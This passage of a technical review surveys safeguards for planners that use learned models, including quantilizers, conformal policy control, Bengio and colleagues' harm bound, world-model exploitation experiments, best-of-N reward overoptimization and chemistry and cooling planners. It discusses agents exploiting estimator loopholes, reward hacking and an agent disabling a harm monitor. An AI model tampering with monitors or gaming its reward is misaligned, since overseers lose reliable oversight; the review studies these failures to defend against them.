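The coverage formula also applies to harmful plans. Drawing more plans raises both the chance that the set contains a good plan and the chance that it contains a disastrous one that looks good. Tao and Wang's precaution of spreading 5% of the probability over all the stops also raises both chances. If a tenth of all stops were disastrous and the network never proposed them, this precaution would put at least one in the set of 32 about 15% of the time.

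Taylor (2016) proposed the *quantilizer*, which ranks plans by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction q of the proposal distribution, instead of taking the best plan. This raises no plan's probability by more than a factor of 1/q, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of a single plan drawn from the full proposal distribution. If q = 10% and a plan drawn from the full distribution fails 0.1% of the time, the quantilizer's plan fails at most 1% of the time.

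The best of ten draws has the same limit of ten times the base rate, but it lies on average about 9% of the way down the ranking, compared with 5% for the quantilizer's choice. The quantilizer therefore gets a higher-ranked plan on average for the same worst-case harm, but it needs many samples or some other way to find where the top fraction begins.

These guarantees depend on the proposal network already being safe. A network that imitates careful human drivers may have a low base failure rate, but that rate has to be measured in the situations where the planner will use the network. Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantees. If each of ten successive choices can double the probability of an action, a particular sequence of ten actions can become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. Applying the quantilizer once to complete plans avoids this, but replanning after every step brings the problem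 back.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use data to decide how far a new policy may depart from a safe one. For any new policy,

E_new[harm] = E_safe[(π_new(a) / π_safe(a)) · harm]

so records of the safe policy's actions provide an estimate of the new policy's risk. An agent could estimate the risk of many policies this way and take the most ambitious one that seems safe, but Prinster and colleagues point out that this selection favours estimates that understate the risk.

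The method caps the ratio π_new/π_safe at a threshold β. It starts close to the safe policy and raises β only as long as every policy along the way meets the risk limit with an added margin. Once a policy fails this test, the method can't choose a later one that looks safe by luck. The agent then enforces the cap by rejecting some of the new policy's proposed actions.

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected harm stays within the limit with a finite amount of data, without assuming a correct model of the world. The proof assumes that the environment stays the same and that small changes in the data don't alter the chosen threshold too much. In their experiments on designing biological molecules, a moderate risk limit improved the results because the agent wasted fewer tests on designs that couldn't work.

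The method also needs the probability that the new policy takes each action. A tree search that always takes its most visited action gives that action a probability of one. If the safe policy takes the same action 1% of the time, the ratio of the two probabilities is 100, so a strict limit on this ratio would reject most of the search's departures from the safe policy.

### A bound from cautious theories

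*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives a bound on the probability of harm that remains valid when a planner optimises against it. The paper starts with a list of *theories*, each a complete description of how the data arise, including how likely each action is to cause harm. Bayes' rule gives each theory a posterior probability based on its prior probability and how well it predicted the data.

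An ordinary risk estimate averages over the theories. Suppose three theories remain:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 8% | 1% |
| 3 | 2% | 30% |

The average is about 0.8%, but if theory 3 is true, the real risk is 30%. Bengio and colleagues instead keep every theory that is plausible enough and take the highest risk any of them predicts. They rank the theories from most to least probable under the posterior and keep a theory if its probability is at least α times the total for itself and all the theories ranked above it. With α = 0.05, theory 3 is excluded because 2% is less than 5% of 100%, so the bound is 1%. With α = 0.01, theory 3 is included and the bound is 30%.

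The proof relies on the fact that evidence is unlikely to push the true theory's posterior far below its prior. If δ is the permitted chance of error, the probability that this posterior ever falls below δ times the prior is at most δ. For example, if δ is 5% and the true theory has a prior of 10%, its posterior has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below 0.5%. As long as α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the kept set contains the true theory at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. Whenever the set contains the true theory, the highest risk in the set is at least the true risk.

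The guarantee holds for all actions and times simultaneously. A planner can therefore examine a billion actions and pick the one with the lowest bound without weakening the guarantee, so it doesn't need the union bound's correction for selection. The data also don't have to be independent, so the planner's earlier choices may influence what it observes. For independent data from a fixed source, Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result that, after enough observations, the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm does not understate the true risk. The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough.

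Guaranteeing safety with these bounds requires caution, which reduces the agent's reward. Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms, whose rewards depend on which of 1,024 hidden settings it has. The machine explodes if a reward is too high. With α close to 1, the safety check rarely rejected an action and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so the agent earned little. At values in between, the check did about as well as one that used the ordinary average. A 95% guarantee with equal priors on the 1,024 settings requires α below about 0.00005, which is at the cautious end of the range.

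A limit on the risk of each action also has to be strict, because the risks build up over a run. With a limit of 10% per action and up to 25 actions, even a check that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions.

The guarantee's most demanding assumption is that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. The RAMCP planner had the same limitation with its fifteen patient profiles, but here the theory must also describe everything relevant to harm. For a charger, that might include the weather, the state of the tracks and the wear on 250 batteries. A longer list is more likely to include the true theory, but it leaves less prior probability for each theory, so α must be smaller and the bound is usually more conservative.

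Another difficulty is what counts as evidence of harm. One theory may predict actual harm, while another predicts only whether a monitor will record it. Their predictions are identical while the monitor works, so the data can't separate them. If the monitor fails, the data begin to favour the theory about records, and an action that disables the monitor may look safe. Bengio and colleagues suggest that an agent could avoid tampering with the monitor for the first time if the true theory counts tampering as harm and α is small enough to keep both theories in the set.

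Nobody can calculate exact posteriors over theories this detailed, so Bengio and colleagues expect to use neural networks to approximate them and to search for the most cautious plausible theory. If that search misses a theory that predicts disaster, the calculated bound is too low. They say it is an open problem how to ensure that the agent proposing actions has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. A planner that selects the action with the lowest approximate bound again favours actions whose danger the network has missed.

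## Experiments in which more planning made the plan worse

In theory, a planner can favour plans whose cost or risk its model underestimates. To find out how often this happens with real networks, researchers stop a search at different points and run the best plan so far in a simulator. If the predicted result keeps improving while the simulated result gets worse, the search is exploiting the model's errors.

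### Carrying out the plan after every iteration

Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran this test in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* on world models that work with camera images. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and the world model predicts how those numbers change when the agent acts. The user sets a task by supplying an image of the goal. A plan's *predicted cost* is the distance between the numbers the model predicts for the end of the plan and the numbers for the goal image. Its *true cost* is the same distance, but with the predicted numbers replaced by those for the image the simulator produces at the end of the plan.

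In the Wall task, an agent must pass through a door to get from one room to another. The world model is DINO-WM, which other researchers had trained and released, and the planner is the cross-entropy method (CEM). In each iteration, CEM samples 300 sequences of 25 actions and keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost. The released version stops after 30 iterations and returns the average sequence. On each of 148 problems, Tian and colleagues carried out the average sequence after every iteration, always from the same starting state. They repeated the test with LeWM, another released world model, on 200 problems each in Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and TwoRoom, another navigation task.

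| Task | Solved at the best iteration | Solved after 30 iterations | Solved after 60 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, DINO-WM | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Cube, LeWM | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| TwoRoom, LeWM | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Over the full search, the predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 on the three tasks, but the true cost reached its lowest point early and then rose. On Wall, the best iteration was the eleventh, and the predicted cost kept falling after it.

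Tian and colleagues also measured how much of the difference in predicted cost between two sampled plans carried over to their true costs. On Wall, this averaged 85% at iteration 10 but only 44% at iteration 20. The early samples differ a lot in quality, so the plans with the lowest predicted costs are mostly the better ones. Later samples all have low predicted costs, and the model's errors account for most of the remaining differences. This is the optimiser's curse within a single search. Sampling three times as many plans per iteration brought no significant improvement.

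### How often the search gives up a working plan

To compare planners, Tian and colleagues take the problems that each planner solves at some iteration and calculate the share that its final plan fails. They call this share the *adversarial rate*. On Wall, CEM solved 122 of the 148 problems at some iteration, but its final plans failed 64 of those (52%).

The study covered thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used MPPI, a planner that averages all the action sequences it samples, giving more weight to better-scoring ones, instead of keeping only the best few. In seven combinations, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8% of them. The seven include both planners and all three world models.

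The adversarial rate somewhat overstates the damage from a long search. A planner that gets 30 attempts at each problem will solve some by luck and fail them on later attempts, so the rate would be above zero even if success never declined. On Wall, the final plans failed 64 problems that earlier plans had solved, but the net loss was 25, from about 83 problems solved at the best iteration to 58 at the last. On Cube, the corresponding losses were 25 and about nine.

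Tian and colleagues could compare the predicted costs of the failing final plan and an earlier successful plan on 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems. The failing plan had the lower predicted cost every time, so luck doesn't explain why the planner dropped the working plans.

### Why the model's own scores do not reveal the failures

A planner could try to detect such plans and reject them. Tian and colleagues tested several scores that might distinguish failing plans from successful ones, on problems that CEM had already solved at an earlier iteration. They measured each score by its AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failing plan receives a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen successful one. The AUROC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for random guessing.

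| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted end to the nearest training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other tests for unfamiliar predictions | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Better of two scores based on the planned actions | 0.63 | 0.56 |

None of these would be much use for detecting plans that will fail. The tests for unfamiliar predictions do poorly because the search has already selected for a predicted end state that resembles the goal, which is a realistic image. For all but one of the failing plans on Wall, and 95% of those on Cube, the predicted end state was as close to the training data as a real image would be.

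Some failing plans on Wall used larger actions than any in the training data. Limiting every action to the range of that data raised success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.52 and lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 37%. But it lowered success on Cube from 0.64 to 0.61 and on TwoRoom from 0.77 to 0.70. On Cube, only 3% of the actions had been outside the range, and the adversarial rate stayed at 16%. Each action in the remaining adversarial plans on Cube is within the range, but the model mispredicts the result of the whole sequence.

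### Reading the actions back from the prediction

Tian and colleagues' remedy, the *round-trip check*, tests whether the planned actions match the predicted states. A second, small network learns from the recorded data to estimate which action led from one state to the next. During planning, the program applies this network to the predicted states and compares its estimates with the planned actions. For example, the check finds a mismatch if the plan moves the agent ten units to the right but the network estimates a move of six units from the predicted states.

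These world models predict one state for every five actions, which limits what the small network can recover. An agent that moves one unit to the right five times ends up in the same place as one that moves five units at once and then waits. The states before and after the five actions determine only the sum of the actions, so the network estimates that sum. On TwoRoom, its estimates explained 96% of the variation in the sums, while a network trained to recover the individual actions did no better than guessing their average.

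The planner then minimises

predicted cost + λ · (average squared difference between planned and estimated sums)

where the program sets λ in each iteration so that the two terms vary by comparable amounts across the sampled plans. The check doesn't have to identify every bad plan. It only has to add more cost to the bad plans than to the good ones, by enough to reverse the model's mistaken preference. The small network trains in 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 for Cube, and the check adds between 0.2% and 3.1% to the planning time.

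The table gives the share of problems that the final plan solved in all thirteen combinations. (For MPPI, the adversarial rate refers to the average plan and the success rate to a sampled plan, which is what the released planner carries out.)

| Task and world model | Planner | Success without check | Success with check | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, DINO-WM | MPPI | 0.24 | 0.55 | 68% |
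| Wall, DINO-WM | CEM | 0.39 | 0.76 | 52% |
| Reacher, LeWM | CEM | 0.37 | 0.41 | 47% |
| Wall, JEPA-WM | MPPI | 0.56 | 0.94 | 32% |
| Cube, LeWM | MPPI | 0.62 | 0.72 | 17% |
| Cube, LeWM | CEM | 0.64 | 0.79 | 16% |
| Wall, JEPA-WM | CEM | 0.71 | 0.75 | 14% |
| PushT, LeWM | CEM | 0.82 | 0.81 | 8% |
| TwoRoom, LeWM | CEM | 0.77 | 0.81 | 7% |
| TwoRoom, LeWM | MPPI | 0.86 | 0.80 | 7% |
| PushT, JEPA-WM | CEM | 0.67 | 0.52 | 6% |
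| PushT, DINO-WM | CEM | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0% |
| PointMaze, DINO-WM | CEM | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0% |

The check raised success for all seven planners with high adversarial rates, five of them significantly. None of the other six improved significantly, and five had lower success rates with the check. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend running their test first, on about 50 problems, and omitting the check if the planner's adversarial rate is low. The check suits tasks in which actions add up, such as moving across a floor, but it helped little in Reacher, where the actions are torques on the joints of an arm.

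Because the small network is also learned, a search can exploit its errors too. When Tian and colleagues doubled the search on Wall from 30 to 60 iterations, success with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65. Success without the check was only 0.28, so the check seems to slow the decline without stopping it. On Cube and TwoRoom, the longer search made little difference.

### Faulty labels on Wall and the effect of replanning

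The decline on Wall is so steep partly because of a mistake in the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the position labels it moves only one. The model learned from both, so it underestimates by half how far an action moves the agent. As a result, the search chose actions that were too large.

When Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected labels, CEM's success rose to 0.82 without any check, and its adversarial rate fell to 5%. Extra training on the original labels hardly helped. Wall is therefore a poor guide to how much damage a long search usually does, and it accounts for four of the seven planners with high rates. But the faulty model's *validation loss*, its prediction error on data held out from training, looked normal, so someone using only that standard measure would have had no reason to suspect the labels.

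Replanning can hide the problem. In the released procedure for Wall, each search stops after 10 iterations, just before the decline begins, and the agent can plan again from wherever the first plan takes it. The first plan alone solved 54% of the problems without the check and 66% with it. After a second plan, the success rates were 88% and 89%, so replanning nearly eliminated the difference. On Cube, the check still raised success from 70% to 81% even with replanning.

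### Not enough search, or a wrong score

*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to predict when more search will help. The planner's model scores a known solution to each task. If that solution has a lower predicted cost than every plan the search tried, the planner would have chosen it, but the search failed to find it. If any plan the search tried has an equal or lower predicted cost, the model's scoring is at fault.

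They applied this to the block-pushing task PushT and to a set of robot-arm tasks called Metaworld. These are the results with DINO-WM.

| | PushT | Metaworld |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in which the known solution scored best | 29 of 34 | 0 of 67 |
| Solved with the normal search | 62 of 96 | 45 of 112 |
| Solved with four times as many samples | 70 of 96 | 43 of 112 |

On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost in 108 of the 112 tasks without solving more of them. With another world model, JEPA-WM, the larger search solved 34 tasks instead of 27, a difference that could be due to chance.

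The failure came from the model's predictions, not from the way of measuring distance to the goal. On Metaworld, Jia and colleagues found that this measure separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 when applied to images of the actual outcomes, but 0.54 when applied to the model's predictions. The average predicted cost was 0.58 for the known solutions, whose true cost is zero, and 0.32 for CEM's failing plans.

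Whether failures come from search or scoring depends on the model's accuracy as well as the task. Jia and colleagues degraded DINO-WM by storing part of it with fewer bits per number, while keeping the task (PushT) and the planner the same. The share of failures due to scoring rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at six bits and 100% at three. A planner that benefits from more computation could therefore stop benefiting after engineers compress its model to run on cheaper hardware.

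On Wall, Jia and colleagues found mostly search failures, which seems to contradict Tian and colleagues. In 19 of 25 failures, the model predicted a lower cost for a scripted route through the door than for any plan in CEM's final samples. Both findings can be true if CEM finds a working but clumsy plan, drops it for a failing plan with a lower predicted cost, and never samples the direct route, whose predicted cost is lower still. The two groups' versions of the model and the task may also differ.

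*When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026), the smallest of these studies, varied the search effort at a single decision on PushT. With 4, 8 and 12 updates to the plan, the robot completed 9, 8 and 7 of 16 attempts. The two additional failures came from the same scene, so the result only illustrates the effect. In one of them, the longer search cut the predicted cost from 19.7 to 10.3 but turned a success into a failure.

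### The same model as judge and as target

In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) separated comparing plans from improving them, two uses of a world model that a planner usually combines. Their task was AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot navigates a maze. The original planner starts from random plans and adjusts the actions step by step to lower the predicted distance to the goal. Over the first ten steps, the actual distance fell from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps it had risen to 23.4, although the predicted distance had kept falling.

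Liu and colleagues then took eight plans from each of three sources at 300 saved states, carried out all of them, and checked whether the same world model could pick the best of each eight. A random choice would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Source of the eight plans | Model picks the best one | Actual distance for the model's pick | Average underestimate of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long searches by the original planner | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
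| Recorded actions from similar situations | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Proposal network | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The model could rank plans that resembled its training data, but its ranking of heavily optimised plans was no better than chance. The recorded actions were easy to rank but led to poor results, because Liu and colleagues selected them by starting point without regard to the goal. The proposal network uses both the starting point and the goal. Picking the best of 100 of its proposals, with no further optimisation, gave an actual distance of 20.2, better than the original planner achieved with any number of steps.

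This supports the division of work in systems like Tao and Wang's charging planner. A proposal network that imitates recorded behaviour tends to keep the search among plans whose outcomes the model can predict, without needing an estimate of the model's accuracy. This advantage would presumably shrink if the planner drew far more proposals or optimised each one for longer.

Demonstrations can work better without the model. On 168 new Metaworld tasks, Jia and colleagues averaged the 30 recorded action sequences that best matched the robot's current and desired hand positions. This average solved 127 tasks, while the model solved at most 87 when it chose among the same recordings. Without the desired hand position, the average solved only 13.

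### Earlier remedies and their cost in reward

Researchers knew about this problem well before these visual world models existed. In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019), Boney, Di Palo and colleagues described planning with a learned model as an adversarial attack on that model, and noted that a more efficient optimiser is more likely to exploit the model's errors. In one of their cases, as Tian and colleagues describe it, the true return fell over the planning iterations while the predicted return stayed high.

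Their first example was a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. They trained a network on about half a million steps of normal operation, then used 10,000 optimisation steps to find valve settings that would raise production as quickly as possible. The resulting plan changed the valves abruptly, and the simulated plant behaved very differently from the network's prediction. Even with that much data and only three valves to control, the pressure exceeded the safety limit, above which the plant must shut down.

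To keep plans close to familiar behaviour, Boney and colleagues trained a second network, a *denoising autoencoder*, to remove random noise from recorded trajectories. It changes a familiar trajectory very little and an unfamiliar one a lot, so the planner can subtract the size of the change from the predicted reward. With this penalty, the reactor reached its production target in about ten hours, faster than with the hand-designed controllers that produced the training data.

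Boney and colleagues also tested the penalty on Half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. With CEM, the average return was 10,955 without the penalty and 12,967 with it, but returns varied by about 3,000, so the improvement is uncertain. With a gradient-based optimiser, planning failed completely without the penalty and achieved a return of 12,796 with it. When the agent learned from scratch, the penalty helped it run well after a few episodes, but the agent stopped improving after about ten. They found some evidence that this was because the penalty discouraged the agent from trying anything new.

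Another common remedy is to train several models on the same task and penalise plans for which their predictions disagree. Radic Webster and Flach (2021), in *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, trained four networks to predict a pole balancing on a cart, after deleting all the data in which the pole leaned more than six degrees to one side. The planner maximised

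predicted reward − β · disagreement

With the penalty, the pole spent less time in the region without data, even though the planner had no explicit instruction to avoid it. The agent gave up reward to avoid leaning to that side, which was unfamiliar but no more dangerous than leaning to the other, and β controlled this trade-off.

RAZER, the planner in *Mind the Uncertainty* (Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues, 2023), rewards disagreement instead of penalizing it, so that the agent visits unfamiliar places and collects the missing data. It penalizes randomness in the world itself, such as gusts of wind, which more data can't remove. In a maze where the shortest route crosses a windy bridge over lava, this penalty raised the success rate from 58% to 96%. Very large penalties made the agent so cautious that it moved slowly and collected less reward. The bonus for disagreement is useful during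 training but would be dangerous in a planner whose mistakes could do serious harm.

Disagreement also can't reveal errors that all the models share. Tian and colleagues tried penalising disagreement among five versions of the Wall model and reached a success rate of 0.61, compared with 0.76 for the round-trip check. The new versions probably inherited the same faulty position labels and so often agreed on the same wrong prediction.

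### Choosing the best of many answers

The same problem is simpler to test in language models, because the search is just a choice from a list. In *best-of-N* selection, the model generates N answers, and the system returns the one scored highest by a *reward model*, a network trained to predict human preferences.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this selection affects quality. Collecting human judgements for thousands of answers would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of the humans and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. As N grew, the smaller model's score for the chosen answer kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. They found that the gain in the gold score followed the formula

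d · (α − β · d), where d = √(log N − (N − 1)/N)

The quantity d measures how far the selection moves the answers away from what the language model would normally write, and α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.25 as an example, the gain is

| N | 10 | 150 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.38 |

Best-of-N is slow to make plans worse here because d grows slowly with N. CEM reaches the same d much faster. In an idealised search where each iteration moves the samples into the best tenth of the previous ones, ten iterations reach plans that plain sampling would find once in ten billion draws. This may be why CEM's plans can get worse within 30 iterations.

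Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage. Their gold model is also a network, so the fall in its score doesn't prove that people would like the answers less. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) avoids this uncertainty by using school mathematics problems, which have definite answers. Accuracy with ordinary best-of-N selection again rose and then fell as N increased. The paper's remedy, called pessimism, is to lower the scores that the reward model is least certain about.

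Best-of-N selection is also vulnerable in theory. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that it does worse when N is large, and uses a softer rule that doesn't always pick the highest-scoring answer. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) find the same weakness when the chosen answers are judged by how often they win a direct comparison, and propose a variant of best-of-N that provably removes it.

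### An opponent that searches for the errors

In Go, as in chess, the planner simulates moves with the exact rules, so only the proposals and the values are learned. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, an AlphaZero-style program that plays far better than any human. The trained opponent won nearly all its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it loses to human amateurs.

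In the most effective strategy, the opponent lets KataGo surround a group of stones and then gradually surrounds KataGo's stones. KataGo's network misevaluates large ring-shaped groups and keeps rating its position as winning until it is too late to save them. Human players have learned the strategy and beaten strong programs with it.

KataGo lost fewer games with more simulations per move, but it still lost often with far more search than it needs to play at a superhuman level. One would expect roughly this if the capture lies deeper than the search reaches. The search corrects a value only when a branch reaches a position where the mistake becomes obvious, and until then it compares moves using the same wrong values.

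*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences: training the program on positions from the known attack, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and replacing its network with one of a different design. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained opponents beat every defended program, mostly with variations of the same surrounding strategy.

The Go results are a worst case for most planning problems, which have no opponent looking for the planner's mistakes. Wang and colleagues needed an opponent to steer KataGo into positions that it misjudged. But on Wall and Metaworld, the planner's own search was enough to find plans that its model misjudged.

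### From goal cost to learned risk

Most of these studies measured distance to a goal, reward or wins, so applying their results to a learned failure probability is an inference, but there are good reasons for it. A planner that minimises estimated risk selects for low estimates, just as CEM selects for low predicted cost. The data are also likely to be worse, because failures are rare in the records of a competent system.

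A network that learns to estimate risk from real situations can also be less accurate on predicted ones. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports this for a learned planning cost. With one released world model, the average error was 74% larger on predicted images than on real ones, while with another it was 3% larger. Training the cost on both kinds of image reduced the gap from 74% to 11%.

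A planner that uses risk only as a limit is less prone to exploiting errors in the risk estimate, because it gains nothing from lowering the estimate further below the limit. It can still favor plans whose risk is underestimated if dangerous plans earn more reward. Suppose a planner considers 20 dangerous plans that would all earn more than any safe plan, and the network has an independent 5% chance of wrongly placing each one below the limit. The planner then has a 64% chance of choosing a dangerous plan. With 60 such plans, the chance is 95%.

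The evidence on planners with a risk limit is mixed. In a running task with a low ceiling, Vlastelica and colleagues' planner used a learned model to estimate the probability of exceeding the height limit, and it seldom exceeded it. But it sampled fewer than 500 plans per decision, compared with 9,000 in Tian and colleagues' experiments, so the search was much less able to exploit the model's errors. In LightDark, the agent that chose actions using only ConstrainedZero's failure estimate failed in 80% of its episodes, but there were several possible causes besides selection.

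None of these studies took a planner that relies on a learned failure probability, increased its search effort, and measured how often its chosen plans failed. ConstrainedZero would suit this experiment. Researchers could keep the trained network fixed, run the planner with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 simulations per decision, and compare the estimated risk with the actual failure rate each time. If the estimate fell while the failure rate rose, the planner would be exploiting its risk estimate. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 3% would require about 770 episodes at each of the two search settings compared, far more than the usual 100.

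## Evidence from practical use in chemistry, cooling, aviation and driving

Chemists and data-centre operators have used planners with learned parts in their daily work for years. For aviation and driving, the evidence in this section comes from analysis and simulation. Engineers in the four fields made different choices about which checks on a plan to write by hand and which to learn from data.

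### Planning chemical syntheses

Chemists often work out how to make a molecule by reasoning backwards, a method called *retrosynthesis*. They ask which simpler molecules could react to give the target, then which molecules could give those, until they reach molecules they can buy. In planning terms, the state is the set of molecules still needed, and an action applies a reaction rule in reverse to one of them. The plan is complete when every molecule in the set is on a list of available building blocks.

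Segler, Preuss and Waller (2017), in *Learning to Plan Chemical Syntheses*, extracted 301,671 reaction rules from 12.4 million published reactions. On average, about 46,000 of these rules match a given molecule, so there are almost 100 trillion ways to choose three steps in a row. Their planner narrows this down with a tree search that uses the PUCT rule and three neural networks:

1. A proposal network ranks the rules for a molecule. The search keeps at most 50 of them, or fewer if their probabilities already add up to 99.5%.
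2. A filter network predicts whether each proposed reaction would work on this particular molecule, and the search drops the reactions it rejects.
3. A smaller, faster proposal network continues the route at random. The position gets a high value if the continuation ends in building blocks.

The filter was the hardest part to train because chemists rarely publish reactions that fail. Segler and colleagues generated 100 million presumed failures by computer, for example by applying a known reaction at the wrong place in a molecule. The filter separated these from real reactions with an AUROC of 0.99, but that figure measures how well it recognises computer-generated failures. The filter also does not account for catalysts or for reaction conditions such as temperature.

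Segler and colleagues tested the planner on 497 molecules that chemists first reported after the training data ended. Every method in the table could use the same rules.

| Method | Solved | Average time per molecule |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search guided by the network | 95.2% | 13 s |
| Random draws from the network, no tree | 89.5% | 276 s |
| Tree search, network only narrows the choice | 87.1% | 30 s |
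| Best-first search, costs from the network | 84.2% | 39 s |
| Best-first search, hand-written costs | 55.5% | 422 s |

(The paper's text gives 45.6% for the last method.) As in the charging study, the network accounts for most of the improvement. The guided tree search mainly adds speed, since drawing from the network at random solves nearly as many molecules but takes about 21 times as long.

"Solved" means only that the route ends in building blocks. The planner can check this exactly, but it relies on the filter to predict whether the reactions will work, and the filter's errors add up along a route.

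Segler and colleagues asked 45 organic chemists to compare routes without knowing where they came from. For nine molecules, the chemists chose between a published route and one of equal length from the planner. They preferred the planner's route 57% of the time, which was not a significant difference. In another test, they preferred the planner's routes 68% of the time over routes from a search without the proposal and filter networks. *Planning chemical syntheses with deep neural networks and symbolic AI*, in its March 2018 Nature version, concludes that chemists on average considered the planner's routes equivalent to published ones. That is a rather strong conclusion from nine molecules, since votes on the same pair of routes aren't independent. The chemists also judged the routes on paper, whereas somebody had already made the published ones work.

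### From solved routes to working ones

Planners of this kind are now common in the chemical industry. Tu, Choure and colleagues (2025) report in *ASKCOS* that their open-source planner has helped hundreds of chemists and that dozens of companies have used it. Its plausibility filter is based on the one Segler and colleagues described. Saigiridharan, Hassen and colleagues (2024) describe in *AiZynthFinder 4.0* three years of use at the drug company AstraZeneca. Their planner found complete routes for 80% of about 65,000 molecules that the company's chemists had designed, but for only 10% of 100,000 molecules from GDB, a database of structures enumerated by computer that may be impossible to make.

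The solve rate is also a poor measure of progress. Saigiridharan and colleagues found that a 2020 version of their planner solved only about 2% fewer targets than the new one, although they think the routes have improved. In their experience, the planner often mishandles *protecting groups*, which are temporary additions that stop part of a molecule from reacting too early.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReTRACE*, measured how many complete routes are chemically sound. They audited each route with programmed structural checks and then used a language model to look for flaws in every step. On a benchmark of 30 complex molecules, the established planner Retro\* found complete routes for 26, but only 16 of those routes passed the audit. The audit is partly a learned check. A chemist agreed with it on 57 of 59 routes, but those routes covered only six target molecules, and the review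 was not blind.

ReTRACE, the researchers' own system, uses a language model to direct the search. The model chooses which molecule to break down next, calls specialised programs that propose reactions, reads the scores of complete routes and revises weak steps. With GPT-6.2 Astra as the language model, the top-ranked route passed the audit for 29 of the 30 molecules.

More search did not help. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the standard setting produced at least one sound route among the top ten for 90% of the 30 molecules, and the most thorough setting did so for 83%. The difference is only two molecules, but the thorough setting also did slightly worse on two larger benchmarks. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the feedback during the search. A larger search did not help on Metaworld for a similar reason.

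Agreement between different programs was a much better signal. Steps proposed by only one of the specialised programs failed the audit 28.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for steps proposed by two. The programs differ in design and partly in training data, so they are less likely to share errors than the five versions of the Wall model.

In *Chemist-aligned retrosynthesis by ensembling diverse inductive bias models*, Maziarz, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined two differently built networks for the same reason. Industrial chemists preferred the combined predictions to the reactions recorded in the data. However, a learned check can be uncertain. Maziarz and colleagues calibrated two feasibility models to accept about 95% of recorded reactions, but the models still gave different assessments of the quality of one network's proposals.

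There is less laboratory evidence. Xie and colleagues report that chemists made two compounds using ReTRACE's routes, after revising both routes. In one, the chemists moved a coupling step from late in the route to the beginning and protected an acid group that would have caused side reactions. In the other, they kept the overall order and mainly changed the starting materials. Xie and colleagues explicitly do not treat these results as a success rate for unaided planning.

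According to the review *Machine learning-guided strategies for reaction conditions design and optimization* (2024), an earlier project connected ASKCOS to an automated laboratory and made 15 small molecules. The AI system in *Vibe synthesis* (2026) took 722 recorded actions to complete a ten-step synthesis of catharanthine, a precursor of cancer drugs. Chemists had published that route in 1987, so the experiment tested how well the system carries out a known plan and adapts its procedures, not whether it can find a route. In practice, the final checks on a computer-planned route are still a chemist's reading and then the reaction itself. A failed reaction usually wastes only time and materials, which is one reason chemists can use an unreliable planner.

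### Cooling Google's data centres

Google described a planner with a much simpler final check in its own post, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018). Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature, and the system looks for the combination that uses the least energy within its safety constraints. It also calculates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence.

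The system then checks the chosen actions against a list of limits that the data centre's operators wrote. The data centre's local control system checks the actions against its own limits before carrying them out.

The confidence estimate would be weak protection on its own. Among billions of possible actions, it would probably pass some that let the servers overheat, and the search may well choose one of these because cooling too little saves energy. The operators' limits hold however many actions the search compares. If they cap the cooling water's temperature, for example, the search cannot choose a higher one.

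However, limiting the settings protects the servers only if the operators know which settings are safe in all conditions. The servers' future temperature depends on the weather and the workload, so the system has to predict it. Google's system also monitors the constraints continuously and switches to a neutral state if it violates one. Operators can return to the ordinary control rules at any time. This fallback makes it practical to discard doubtful actions, whereas C-MCTS keeps them.

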